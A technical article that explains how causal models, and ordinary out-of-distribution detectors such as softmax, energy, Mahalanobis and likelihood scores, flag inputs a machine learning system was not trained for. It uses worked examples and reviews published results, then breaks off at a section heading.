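# Using causal models to flag inputs a machine learning system does not understand

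## What it means for an input not to fit a causal model

A causal model specifies which quantities in a system influence which others, and by what rule. Engineers and scientists use causal models to predict what would happen if somebody changed part of the system. They can also run a causal model as a monitor alongside a machine learning system. The monitor receives the same observations as the system and issues a warning when one breaks the model's specified relations or falls outside the conditions in which those relations have been tested.

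Machine learning systems need such a monitor because of how they are built. A learned model is a predictor, usually a neural network, fitted to data without any statement of what causes what. It uses whatever patterns in the data help it predict. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that the theory behind a model's accuracy assumes new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. An input from any other distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of images from another hospital's machines and lane markings in another city.

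Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, which we can seldom prove from the input alone. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish OOD inputs from mere outliers, which may come from a sparse region of the training distribution. Misfit with a causal model depends on the observed values themselves, so a program can compute it for one observation at a time. The two properties overlap only partly, because an input from a new distribution can satisfy every relation in the model, and one from the training distribution can violate a relation by chance.

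### The parts of a causal model

A causal model starts from a list of variables and a graph, in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect and no path of arrows leads back to where it began. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. For every variable the model also has a mechanism, the rule that gives the variable's value from the values of its parents. Parents rarely settle a value completely, so the rule includes a noise term, which stands for everything else. Schölkopf and colleagues write this as one assignment per variable:

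X := f(parents of X, U)

Here f is a fixed function and U is the noise term. The noise terms of different variables must be statistically independent. If two of them are dependent, the model is missing a variable that links them.

If the noise terms are independent, the probability of a whole set of values factorises into a product with one factor, P(variable given its parents), for each variable. The same distribution can be split in any order, but in the causal order each factor describes a separate piece of the world. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ, but the physical process that makes high places cold should be nearly the same in both. In the causal split, P(altitude) × P(temperature given altitude), the difference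 is confined to the altitude factor. In the reverse split, P(temperature) × P(altitude given temperature), both factors differ between the countries.

An intervention changes one assignment and leaves the others alone, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value or by altering its rule or its noise. Schölkopf and colleagues add the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms at once. A monitor that tries to identify the one relation at fault relies on this hypothesis, which is plausible for machinery with separate parts but less so for a power failure that disrupts everything at once.

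### A valve and a flow meter

For example, suppose a pipe has a valve and a flow meter. The valve opening V, on a scale from 0 to 100, is Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The flow is F = 2V plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The causal graph is a single arrow from V to F, so the joint distribution has two factors: P(V), which describes how operators set the valve, and P(F given V), which describes how flow depends on the valve opening. Flow has mean 100 and variance 2² × 10² + 5² = 425, so its standard deviation is about 20.6. Past readings of V range from 15 to 88.

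In case A, the valve opening is 85 and the flow is 170. The opening is rare, at 3.5 standard deviations above its mean, but the flow is exactly twice the opening. In case B, the opening is 50 and the flow is 120. Neither value would trip an alarm on its own gauge, since the opening is average and the flow is only 0.97 standard deviations from its mean. But an opening of 50 accounts for a flow of only 100, and the remaining 20 is 4 standard deviations of noise. In case C, the opening is 98, ten units above any on record.

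A common statistical test uses the joint density of V and F. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pair of values lies from the centre of the data, corrected for the spread of each variable and the correlation between them. For two Gaussian variables, the probability of a squared distance of D or more is e^(−D/2). Case A has a squared distance of 12.25, with a probability of about 0.002, and case B has 16, with a probability of about 0.0003. The test flags both and otherwise shows only that B is somewhat rarer. If the flow in case B were lowered to 117.5, the two cases would have the same score.

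The factorised model keeps each variable's noise term separate, while the joint score combines them into one number. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) shows that, for linear rules with independent noise, the squared Mahalanobis distance is exactly the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance. V has no parents here, so its whole deviation from the mean counts as its noise.

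| Case | V | F | Score for V | Score for F given V | Sum | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 170 | 12.25 | 0 | 12.25 | 0.002 |
| B | 50 | 120 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| C, if the flow obeys the rule | 98 | 196 | 23.04 | 0 | 23.04 | 0.00001 |

In case A all of the strangeness comes from the valve setting, and in case B it all comes from the step from valve to flow. (Other kinds of model need other scores, which are covered in "Finding which causal relation an input breaks".) The zero in the last row may be wrong, because it comes from a rule that has never been tested on readings above 88.

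The split has to follow the causal direction to locate the fault. Writing the same distribution as P(F) × P(V given F) also gives two numbers for case B, 0.94 for the flow and 15.06 for the valve given the flow. The sum is still 16, but nearly all of it now falls on the valve, which is in its usual position, so a technician would inspect the wrong part. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that an anomaly that is likely given its parents originates in them, regardless of how likely it is given its children.

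The variable with the most extreme value is not necessarily the source of an anomaly. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a cause with standard deviation 1 takes the value 2, and noise adds 1, so the effect is 3. That is about 2.1 of the effect's own standard deviations, which makes the effect a stronger outlier than the cause. But noise of one standard deviation is common, and most of the effect's deviation came from the cause.

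### Which misfits call for a warning

**A rare but covered event.** Case A needs no warning of misfit. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark in which an agent meets unfamiliar objects in a modified version of Minecraft, distinguishes outliers from novelties. An outlier is a rare event that the existing model allows for, whereas a novelty is a reason to revise the model. A log entry such as "valve unusually far open, flow as predicted" would be enough for case A. A more prominent alert would soon become a nuisance, because a plant that takes one reading a minute would see joint scores as high as case A's about three times a day with nothing wrong. Operators may have their own reasons to worry about a valve at 85, but those reasons concern the plant, not the accuracy of the causal model. The model also covers some events better than others. Only about two readings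 in ten thousand reach 85, so there is little evidence for the rule at that level.

**A broken mechanism.** Case B calls for a warning that names the relation: "Flow is 120. A valve opening of 50 accounts for 100, give or take 5. The relation from valve to flow may not hold." A reader can then check the meter and the pipe, and knows to distrust the flow if a learned model uses it as an input. The warning says "may" because a single reading like case B fits a freak noise value of 20 and a slope that has risen from 2 to 2.4 equally well. Gaussian noise deviates from its mean by 4 standard deviations about once in 16,000 readings, or every eleven days at one reading a minute. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on detecting outliers in tables of data, generates artificial anomalies from causal models in two ways. It either adds a burst of extra noise, which leaves the rule intact, or cuts or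 reverses an arrow.

The opposite error is easier to overlook. If the flow meter sticks at 100, the mechanism is completely broken, but every reading taken with the valve near 50 still passes the check. The check detects the fault only when the valve moves. At an opening of 60, for example, the reading of 100 is 4 standard deviations too low.

In case C, the input lies in an **untested region**, so the warning is due before the flow reading arrives: "Valve at 98, no past reading above 88. The predicted flow of 196 extends the rule beyond the data." The warning should not report a fault. If the flow turns out to be 180, the noise is −3.2 standard deviations, which looks much like a broken mechanism. More likely, the last few degrees of opening add little flow, so the straight line was always wrong there and nothing broke. "Recognising inputs the causal model does not cover" explains how to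 draw the border of the tested region, especially with many variables.

**A missing variable.** Suppose a second pump, absent from the model, sometimes runs and adds 20 to the flow. With the valve at 50, the meter reads 120, exactly as in case B, but every part of the plant is working. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) gives a larger example. Astronomers know of two planets and have a model that has always worked, until a third, unknown planet makes the two move in a way that contradicts it. Refining the two-planet model will not help. A missing variable and a broken mechanism can't be told apart from a single reading, so the warning for case B should end with "or a cause outside the model is at work". Telling them apart takes many readings. Repeated errors near +20, or noise terms of two variables that rise and fall together, point to something the model leaves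 out.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. In the valve model, the scatter of 5 around the line is aleatoric. Doubt over whether the slope is 2 or 2.02 is epistemic, and more readings will reduce it. Gansch and Adee, who work on automated driving at Bosch, add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which comes from relevant things the model omits altogether. They separate it because it needs a different remedy. In their example, a camera system has categories only for cars and pedestrians. More observation improves the estimate of how often it confuses the two, but handling other kinds of objects requires a new study of the roads and a larger model.

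Whether variation counts as randomness or ignorance depends on the model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model that tracks more variables may explain what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. Suppose the plant installs a pressure gauge, and pressure turns out to explain 16 of the 25 units of noise variance. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 3. A flow that is off by 12 after allowing for pressure is now 4 standard deviations out, whereas against the old noise it was an unremarkable 2.4. Much of the apparent randomness was ignorance, and it made faults harder to detect. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, reports that theorists disagree about what to call such noise. Some call it aleatoric if the chosen class of models cannot remove it, while others reject that label if a better-suited class could.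 A monitor can only score readings against the model it has, so in practice it follows the first convention and, as a result, misses faults when the model is crude.

Case C does not fit the textbook distinction, which defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition fails in general, using a small example. All training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second place, the label equals a hidden bit, and the task is to predict it. An observer with a million training examples knows no more about that label than one with none, but a single observation at the second place reveals it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere reduces.

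The valve at 98 belongs to the latter part, although a routine calculation would hide this. If we fit a straight line to 10,000 past readings, the standard error of the average flow at V = 98 is about 0.25. That figure is correct if the line continues to 98. More readings between 15 and 88 would shrink the error further, but they wouldn't show whether the line continues. Deliberate trials need far fewer readings. In a noisy version of Young's construction, where a label at the second place is wrong one time in ten, the remaining uncertainty after k looks is at most 0.6^k in natural-log units, so ten looks bring it below 0.01. The engineer can similarly open the valve to 98 several times and record the flow. Real valves are less tidy than a hidden bit, but a few such trials should still be more informative about the flow at 98 than years of ordinary logging.

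### Detecting an odd input and predicting well on it

A separate line of research tries to make the model right on OOD inputs, so that they don't need to be flagged. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that must tell horses from camels. In its training pictures the horses stand on grass and the camels in desert, so it may well learn to use the background. The proposed remedy is to train the classifier to give the same answer when the picture changes in ways that leave the animal's shape alone, such as flipping or rotation. If this works, the classifier will correctly identify a camel on grass even though the picture is OOD.

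The valve example shows why the two aims need different tests. Suppose the plant takes on a new product and operators now keep V around 80, with the same spread as before. More than half of the readings would then have a joint probability of about 0.011 or less under the old distribution. A detector of unusual inputs would raise alarms constantly, even though a predictor that had learned the slope of 2 would be as accurate as before. In case B, by contrast, the input V = 50 is about as typical as an input can be, but any predictor that sees only the valve will predict 100 and be off by 20, however well it generalises.

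Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar objects can make it worse at recognizing altered versions of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and also trained it to give low-confidence predictions for a collection of unrelated images. The classifier became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10 per cent.

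Researchers disagree about which shifts a model should handle. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates covariate shift, a change in what the inputs look like, from semantic shift, such as the arrival of new classes. Some researchers hold that models should cope with every covariate shift and that detectors should look only for semantic ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) rejects this for high-risk uses because covariate shifts range from harmless blemishes to artefacts that leave the task without a sensible answer, though it concedes that there is no agreed boundary. That objection seems right, and a causal model offers a rough boundary. The predictor should handle changes in how often the causes take their various values within the tested range, while a change in a mechanism or a step outside that range should raise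 the alarm. Someone must name the variables before this rule can be applied. As Schölkopf and colleagues observe, most work on causality takes the variables as given, and finding them in raw data such as pixels is an open problem.

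## How ordinary out-of-distribution detectors work and where they fail

The usual OOD detector takes an already trained network, computes one number for each input, and flags the input if that number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Because it uses a network that is already trained, it is easy to add to an existing system. It works directly on pixels and needs no list of variables or causal graph. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute this number.

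### Scores taken from a classifier

An image classifier works in two stages. Many layers turn the picture into a list of numbers z, its features. A final layer then multiplies the features by a weight vector w_c for each class c, which gives one number per class, the logit ℓ_c = w_c · z. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(c | x) = e^(ℓ_c) / Σ_k e^(ℓ_k)

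The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these probabilities. A low value counts as a sign that the input is OOD. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 4 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −3. The energy score keeps the overall size as well:

E(x) = log Σ_c e^(ℓ_c)

It is about 10 for the first pair and about 3 for the second. Familiar images tend to produce a large logit for some class, so here too a low value is suspicious. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, which reverses the reading.)

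Mahalanobis distance leaves the logits out and measures how far the features lie from the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance of the features around those averages. This is the same squared distance as in the valve example, but computed on learned features instead of gauge readings.

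Suppose a small network tells cars from trucks using two features, the height of the body (z₁) and the strength of the evidence of wheels in the image (z₂). Trucks average (1, 1) and cars average (−1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each feature and no correlation. Both kinds of vehicle have wheels, so the final layer ignores z₂ and computes a truck logit of 3z₁ and a car logit of −3z₁. If the camera fails and sends random static with features (1.2, −1), the logits are 3.6 and −3.6, and the network labels the static a truck with probability 0.9993.

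| Input | Features | MSP | Energy | Squared distance | Squared distance without z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truck | (1, 1) | 0.9975 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Small pick-up | (0.1, 1) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Random static | (1.2, −1) | 0.9993 | 3.60 | 64.6 | 0.6 |

By MSP and energy, the static looks more like a truck than the average truck does, and a real pick-up near the boundary between the classes looks like the outlier. The distance ranks the static as the strangest of the three, but only because this network happens to compute z₂, a wheel feature that nothing in the task of separating cars from trucks rewards. Without z₂, the static sits well inside the truck cluster and passes every test, as the last column shows.

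Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks nearly as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model approximates p(x), the distribution of the pictures themselves, which seems much closer to what an OOD detector needs than a classifier's estimate of the probability of a label given a picture. A density detector uses −log p(x) as its score. A reconstruction detector damages or compresses the input, has the model restore it, and measures the error ‖x − r(x)‖, where r(x) is the restored version. This method relies on the model accurately restoring only the kind of picture that was in its training data.

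Results from 2019 to 2021 clearly show that, in the density version, a good model of ordinary data can be a bad detector, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, trained a model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then used its likelihoods to score SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The AUROC was 0.083, meaning that in about 92 per cent of random pairs, the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph. Detection was even worse for pictures of one flat colour, with an AUROC of 0.024, but it was perfect for random noise.

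Their diagnosis was input complexity: simple pictures get high likelihoods whatever they show. When Serrà and colleagues averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, until only a flat colour remained, the likelihood rose as the pictures became simpler. They measured complexity as L(x), the size of the picture after lossless compression, in bits per dimension (one dimension is one colour value of one pixel). For models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the log-likelihood was below −0.9. Their corrected score subtracts it:

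S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. Suppose a photograph costs 3.5 bits under the model and 5 under the compressor, and a house number costs 2.5 and 3. Likelihood alone makes the house number look more ordinary. The corrected scores are −1.5 and −0.5, and since a high S means OOD, the house number is now the stranger one. On the real data, the correction raised Glow's AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. It did less for CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of other objects, where AUROC went from 0.582 to 0.736. With PixelCNN++, a different generative model, the gain on CIFAR-100 was negligible (0.526 to 0.535).

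Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed another diagnosis, typicality, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions. In a Gaussian with that many dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 units away from it. The centre has the highest likelihood of all and would practically never turn up. A detector should therefore flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and raises an alarm if

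| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | > ε

where H is the average of −log p over the training data, and resampled batches of held-out ordinary data set the threshold ε. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of SVHN batches of two and every batch of ten, at a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. A monitor that has to judge inputs one at a time would presumably get less out of it. The test also has blind spots. It flagged only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches even at a batch size of 150, and for a model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR pictures were too similar for any threshold to separate.

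Even a perfect model can reverse the order. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood that a model P gives to data from another distribution Q into two terms:

average of log p(x) over Q = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far the data distribution Q is from the model P, and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied the data from Q are. If ordinary readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model describes them exactly, their average log density is −1.42. New readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 come from a different distribution, but their average log density is higher, at −0.92. The divergence lowers the average by 1.81, but the new readings' lower entropy raises it by 2.30. House numbers vary less than the CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and ships, so a model of those photographs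 could give house numbers a higher average log-likelihood for the same reason. Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood cancels the entropy term on average, and a compressor is in effect such a second model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that poor fit may also be to blame. If house numbers lay wholly outside the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give them an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, and real models do not.

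Li and colleagues think a better density model would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, ordinary readings have mean 0 and OOD readings have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the ordinary data assigns the same density to readings of −2 and +2, giving an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92 because it ranks readings by how far right they lie, which happens to be the direction of the OOD readings.

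They object to typicality on similar grounds, because somebody has to choose which summary of a point matters. A point at the centre of the high-dimensional Gaussian is very atypical when judged by its distance from the centre, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates. Newer models also fail in some cases. A Diffusion Transformer, an image generator from 2023, did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on pictures of textures.

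### Uncertainty and distance are not the same as being OOD

Li and colleagues mainly criticise classifier-based scores. MSP and energy reflect how clearly a classifier favours one of its labels, while distance reflects how unusual the features are. None of these scores is the probability that the input came from another distribution, and Li and colleagues use experiments to look for cases where the scores do not track that probability.

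Classifiers make low-confidence predictions on some inputs from the training distribution. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes many pictures that show several objects and so have more than one right label, and classifiers are less confident about these. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, the AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers also make high-confidence predictions on some OOD inputs. They labelled pictures of striped textures so confidently that detection was close to chance.

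With a threshold that flags 5 per cent of ordinary images, MSP missed an average of 66.5 per cent of OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD collections. Random flagging at that rate would miss 95 per cent, so the score is informative. In one test on text, a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 96 per cent accuracy, received sentence pairs based on image captions instead of its usual mix of genres. The uncertainty scores, MSP included, missed 95 to 96 per cent of these pairs, about as many as random flagging would.

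Distance scores fail when the network has not learned the features that distinguish a new input from the training data, as with the missing wheel feature. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because separating cats from airplanes and trucks does not require the features that separate cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

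To see how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that gets labelled examples of both ordinary and OOD features, which no real detector has. The oracle still made mistakes on the harder collections, and they treat its error as a lower bound for every feature-based method. Strictly, the bound applies only to linear rules, and a curved boundary might do better. But the oracle outperforms real detectors by so much that the point is hard to dismiss.

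Much of the remaining error comes from features that don't help distinguish ordinary inputs from OOD ones. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separate a given OOD collection from ordinary inputs improved Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depend on the collection. In one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and wildlife photographs worse.

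They also tested the popular repairs:

- **Combining scores.** Adding MSP to Mahalanobis distance helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or wildlife photographs.
- **Training on outliers.** Besides the loss of accuracy on altered pictures described earlier, this did nothing for the detection of handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the outliers in training.
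- **Adding a class for "anything else".** A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like the classes it had learned.
- **Estimating epistemic uncertainty.** Li and colleagues used a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and detection got worse. This agrees with Young's coin-flip example.
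- **Using larger networks and more data.** This helped most. The share of ImageNet-OOD pictures that MSP missed fell from 77 per cent with ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, to 56 per cent with a very large one pre-trained on internet-scale data. Even for the large network, the oracle's error stayed above 5 per cent.

Training a classifier does not seem to guarantee that its scores will flag every unfamiliar input. The scores may still help detect particular kinds, and the gains from scale suggest that richer features catch some of the inputs that would otherwise be missed.

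### What newer detectors achieve

Designers of newer detectors have tried to get more out of the same features. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, begin from the complaint that no existing score is dependable across networks. A nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 81.5 per cent with one network and 44.8, worse than chance, with another. (The second figure comes from a test with only 1 per cent of the training data to compare against. With all of it, the score was 77.8.)

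CORE splits the feature vector in two. One part points along the weight vector w of the predicted class, and the other is what remains:

z∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

The logit of the predicted class depends only on the first part. Yang and colleagues found that the remainder, z⊥, tends to point in a similar direction for members of the same class, so they measure the cosine between z⊥ and the average remainder for that class. CORE puts this cosine and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. In the car and truck example, the remainder is the wheel feature. Its cosine is +1 for an average truck and −1 for the static, so CORE would flag the static that MSP and energy miss.

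The tests covered five combinations of network and training set, with eight OOD collections for each.

| Detector | Average AUROC (%) | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | ViT on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2 | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.5 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| ComboOOD (two distances added) | 80.5 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| CORE | 84.9 | 82.1 | 84.3 |

CORE had the highest average of the 17 detectors in the comparison and came first in all three ImageNet settings. Its advantage is mostly that it performs consistently across settings. ComboOOD clearly beat it on CIFAR-100 but fell behind even MSP on the ImageNet network in the last column. Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's consistency to the right angle between the two parts, which they say makes the failures of the two scores approximately independent. A right angle between vectors does not make the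 scores statistically independent, and the correlations they report are 0.30 and 0.40. Combining the scores still clearly helps, since the cosine alone has a lower average of 81.3.

These are the developers' own tests, and the remaining error is large. At a true positive rate of 95 per cent, CORE's average false positive rate is 59.2 per cent, so a threshold that classifies nearly all of one kind of image correctly misclassifies more than half of the other kind. The number of false alarms in use also depends on how rare OOD inputs are (see "Setting the alarm threshold and measuring whether the alarm works"). CORE also has the problem of missing features, because if dogs and cats have the same features, they have the same remainders.

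Simple scores are sometimes enough. With Swin-B, a large ImageNet network, energy alone had an AUROC of 95.2 per cent on wildlife photographs, against 98.6 for CORE. When the OOD images closely resembled the training set, as with CIFAR-10 pictures given to a CIFAR-100 network, energy scored slightly higher than CORE, at 79.2 against 77.4. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that several detectors for CIFAR-10 networks kept a high AUROC across a range of shifts, including butterflies and handwritten digits. An energy score takes almost no computation, and it may be all a system needs if it expects OOD inputs to be very different from its training data and sends every flagged input to a person.

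It will not tell that person what is wrong. Jaziri and colleagues found that the scores for different kinds of OOD input overlapped heavily, so sorting inputs by kind worked much less well than detecting them. They also prove that for any single score that gives different inputs the same value, there are two different OOD distributions whose scores are distributed exactly like those of ordinary data. A detector that uses only that score will flag inputs from these distributions no more often than ordinary inputs. The joint score in the valve example had a milder form of this weakness.

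### What a detector can learn from ordinary data alone

All these detectors learn from ordinary data and must then recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies when any method could do this. It builds on a 2022 paper in which Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that the task can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. One obstacle is that ordinary and OOD inputs may take the same values, in which case no detector can be right every time.

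Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can fail even when ordinary and OOD inputs never share a value. For example, ordinary readings might fall anywhere between 0 and 1 except at one value, which every OOD reading has. Any finite set of ordinary readings leaves out almost every value, so it can't reveal which one marks OOD inputs. They prove that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all cases with separate values, where α is the share of inputs that are OOD. If a tenth of inputs are OOD, this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

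Further assumptions change the result. The table separates two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, a large enough sample always works, but how large it must be depends on the unknown distribution. In the stronger kind, the accuracy we want determines a sufficient sample size in advance.

| Assumption, besides separate values | Enough data will do | Sample size known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
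| A gap of known width between ordinary and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
| A known limit on how abruptly the density of ordinary (or of OOD) inputs changes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Ordinary inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not with two or more variables | Not with two or more variables |
| A convex region, and ordinary inputs have a probability density | Yes | Not with two or more variables |

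The positive results rely on simple methods. If a gap of width τ separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example, because no OOD input comes that close. If the in-distribution region is convex, a detector can accept the smallest convex shape that contains the training data. For a single variable, that shape is the range from the lowest past reading to the highest, which is 15 to 88 for the valve. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties like these.

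Detecting OOD inputs therefore requires some assumption about how they relate to ordinary ones, but the theorems give no special role to causal assumptions. None of the conditions in the table involves causes, and a correct causal graph guarantees neither a gap nor a convex region. In the valve model the noise is Gaussian, so a working plant can produce any reading that a faulty one can, and no causal check on it can be free of error. Scoring each mechanism separately does not escape the proof by Jaziri and colleagues either, because their construction also applies to a list of scores that leaves out part of the input.

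A causal model adds, through the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, an assumption about the OOD inputs themselves. This provides information about p(x | OOD), the half of the ratio that a density model lacks. It also determines which summaries of the data to look at, a choice that typicality leaves open. The assumption helps only if it is true of the system at hand and there are variables to state it in. For images, one option is to look for these variables inside the network, as in "Checking a neural network's predictions against the causal model". A distance detector also relies on an assumption, that foreign inputs land far away in feature space, but there is little to check it against until a foreign input arrives. A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent of one another, which an engineer can test on ordinary data before the monitor goes into use.

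## Writing the causal model and testing it against data

To build a causal model for a monitor, someone must choose the variables, draw the arrows, write down the conditions under which the arrows should hold, and fit a mechanism to each variable. Engineers can then test the independences that the graph implies.

### Building a network from expert statements

Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built such a model for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Their test car had four lidars on its roof, and a neural network detected objects from the measurements. They wanted to find the conditions in which the system misses an object. Two lidar specialists supplied the causal knowledge.

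The candidate variables came from the specialists and from ISO/PAS 21448, an industry specification on hazards that can arise even when no component is faulty. Adee and colleagues kept seven for which they had data: weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion (how much of the object is hidden), truncation (how much of it is cut off) and whether the system missed the object. A monitor also needs its variables' values while the system is running, but a car on the road would not have all of them. Adee and colleagues identified misses afterwards by comparing the detections with labelled true positions, which are not available on the road. A car can also hardly measure how much of an object is hidden if it has not detected the object. The network could still estimate how likely a miss is in the current weather and light.

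The specialists stated their knowledge as three propositions, which Adee and colleagues turned into arrows:

- Truncation and occlusion may influence misses.
- Weather may affect road condition and illumination, which in turn can affect misses.
- Road condition and illumination can affect reflection, which in turn can affect misses.

A wet road might cause misses only through its reflections, or it might also cause them in another way, such as through spray. If reflection is the only path, a wet road should bring no more misses than a dry one among scenes with the same reflection, occlusion and truncation. A direct arrow from road condition to misses would allow a difference. Leaving an arrow out is therefore a stronger claim than drawing one, so it is worth asking experts about the missing arrows too.

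The relevant variables also depend on the context. Adee and colleagues compare a study of false radar detections on a highway, where steel bridges and tin cans may matter, with a study of lidar position errors in a town, where weather, exhaust gases and reflections may matter. Their own data came mostly from highways near Stuttgart, and they left out objects more than 140 metres away along one axis or 50 metres along the other. The written record of the model should include such limits, because a user may otherwise apply it in city traffic, where nobody has tested its causal links.

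Each variable in this network has a few discrete states, so its mechanism is a table of probabilities with one row for every combination of its parents' states. Adee and colleagues filled in the tables by counting:

P(x | u) = M(u, x) / M(u)

Here M(u) is the number of records with parent states u, and M(u, x) is the number of those in which the variable has the value x. If the system missed 10 of 40 largely hidden objects, the estimated miss rate for such objects is 0.25. For gauge readings such as valve opening and flow, the mechanism would instead be a regression on the parents, and the leftover errors would serve as a sample of the noise.

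Counting needs a lot of data. Because distance matters, Adee and colleagues divided the car's surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and fitted separate tables in each. The area holds about 140 such cells, so their 20,000 or so records average about 140 per cell, spread across all the rows of that cell's tables. For fully visible objects, the miss rate was zero in some cells but higher in neighbouring ones. A monitor that used an estimate of zero would treat a miss in that cell as impossible. One common remedy is to add one imaginary case of each outcome to the counts before dividing. With 12 visible objects and no misses, the estimate becomes 1/14, or about 7 per cent, instead of 0. Adee and colleagues used no such correction, and their specialists wanted more data for these cells. Rare states, such as tunnel lighting, have too little data in every cell.

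The network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72 to 76 per cent, depending on which variable it used as evidence. Adee and colleagues give no accuracy for a guess that ignores the evidence, and they warn that using training and test records from the same roads can inflate such figures. Predictive accuracy is also weak evidence that the arrows point the right way, since a network with some of them reversed could predict equally well.

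### What experts and algorithms miss

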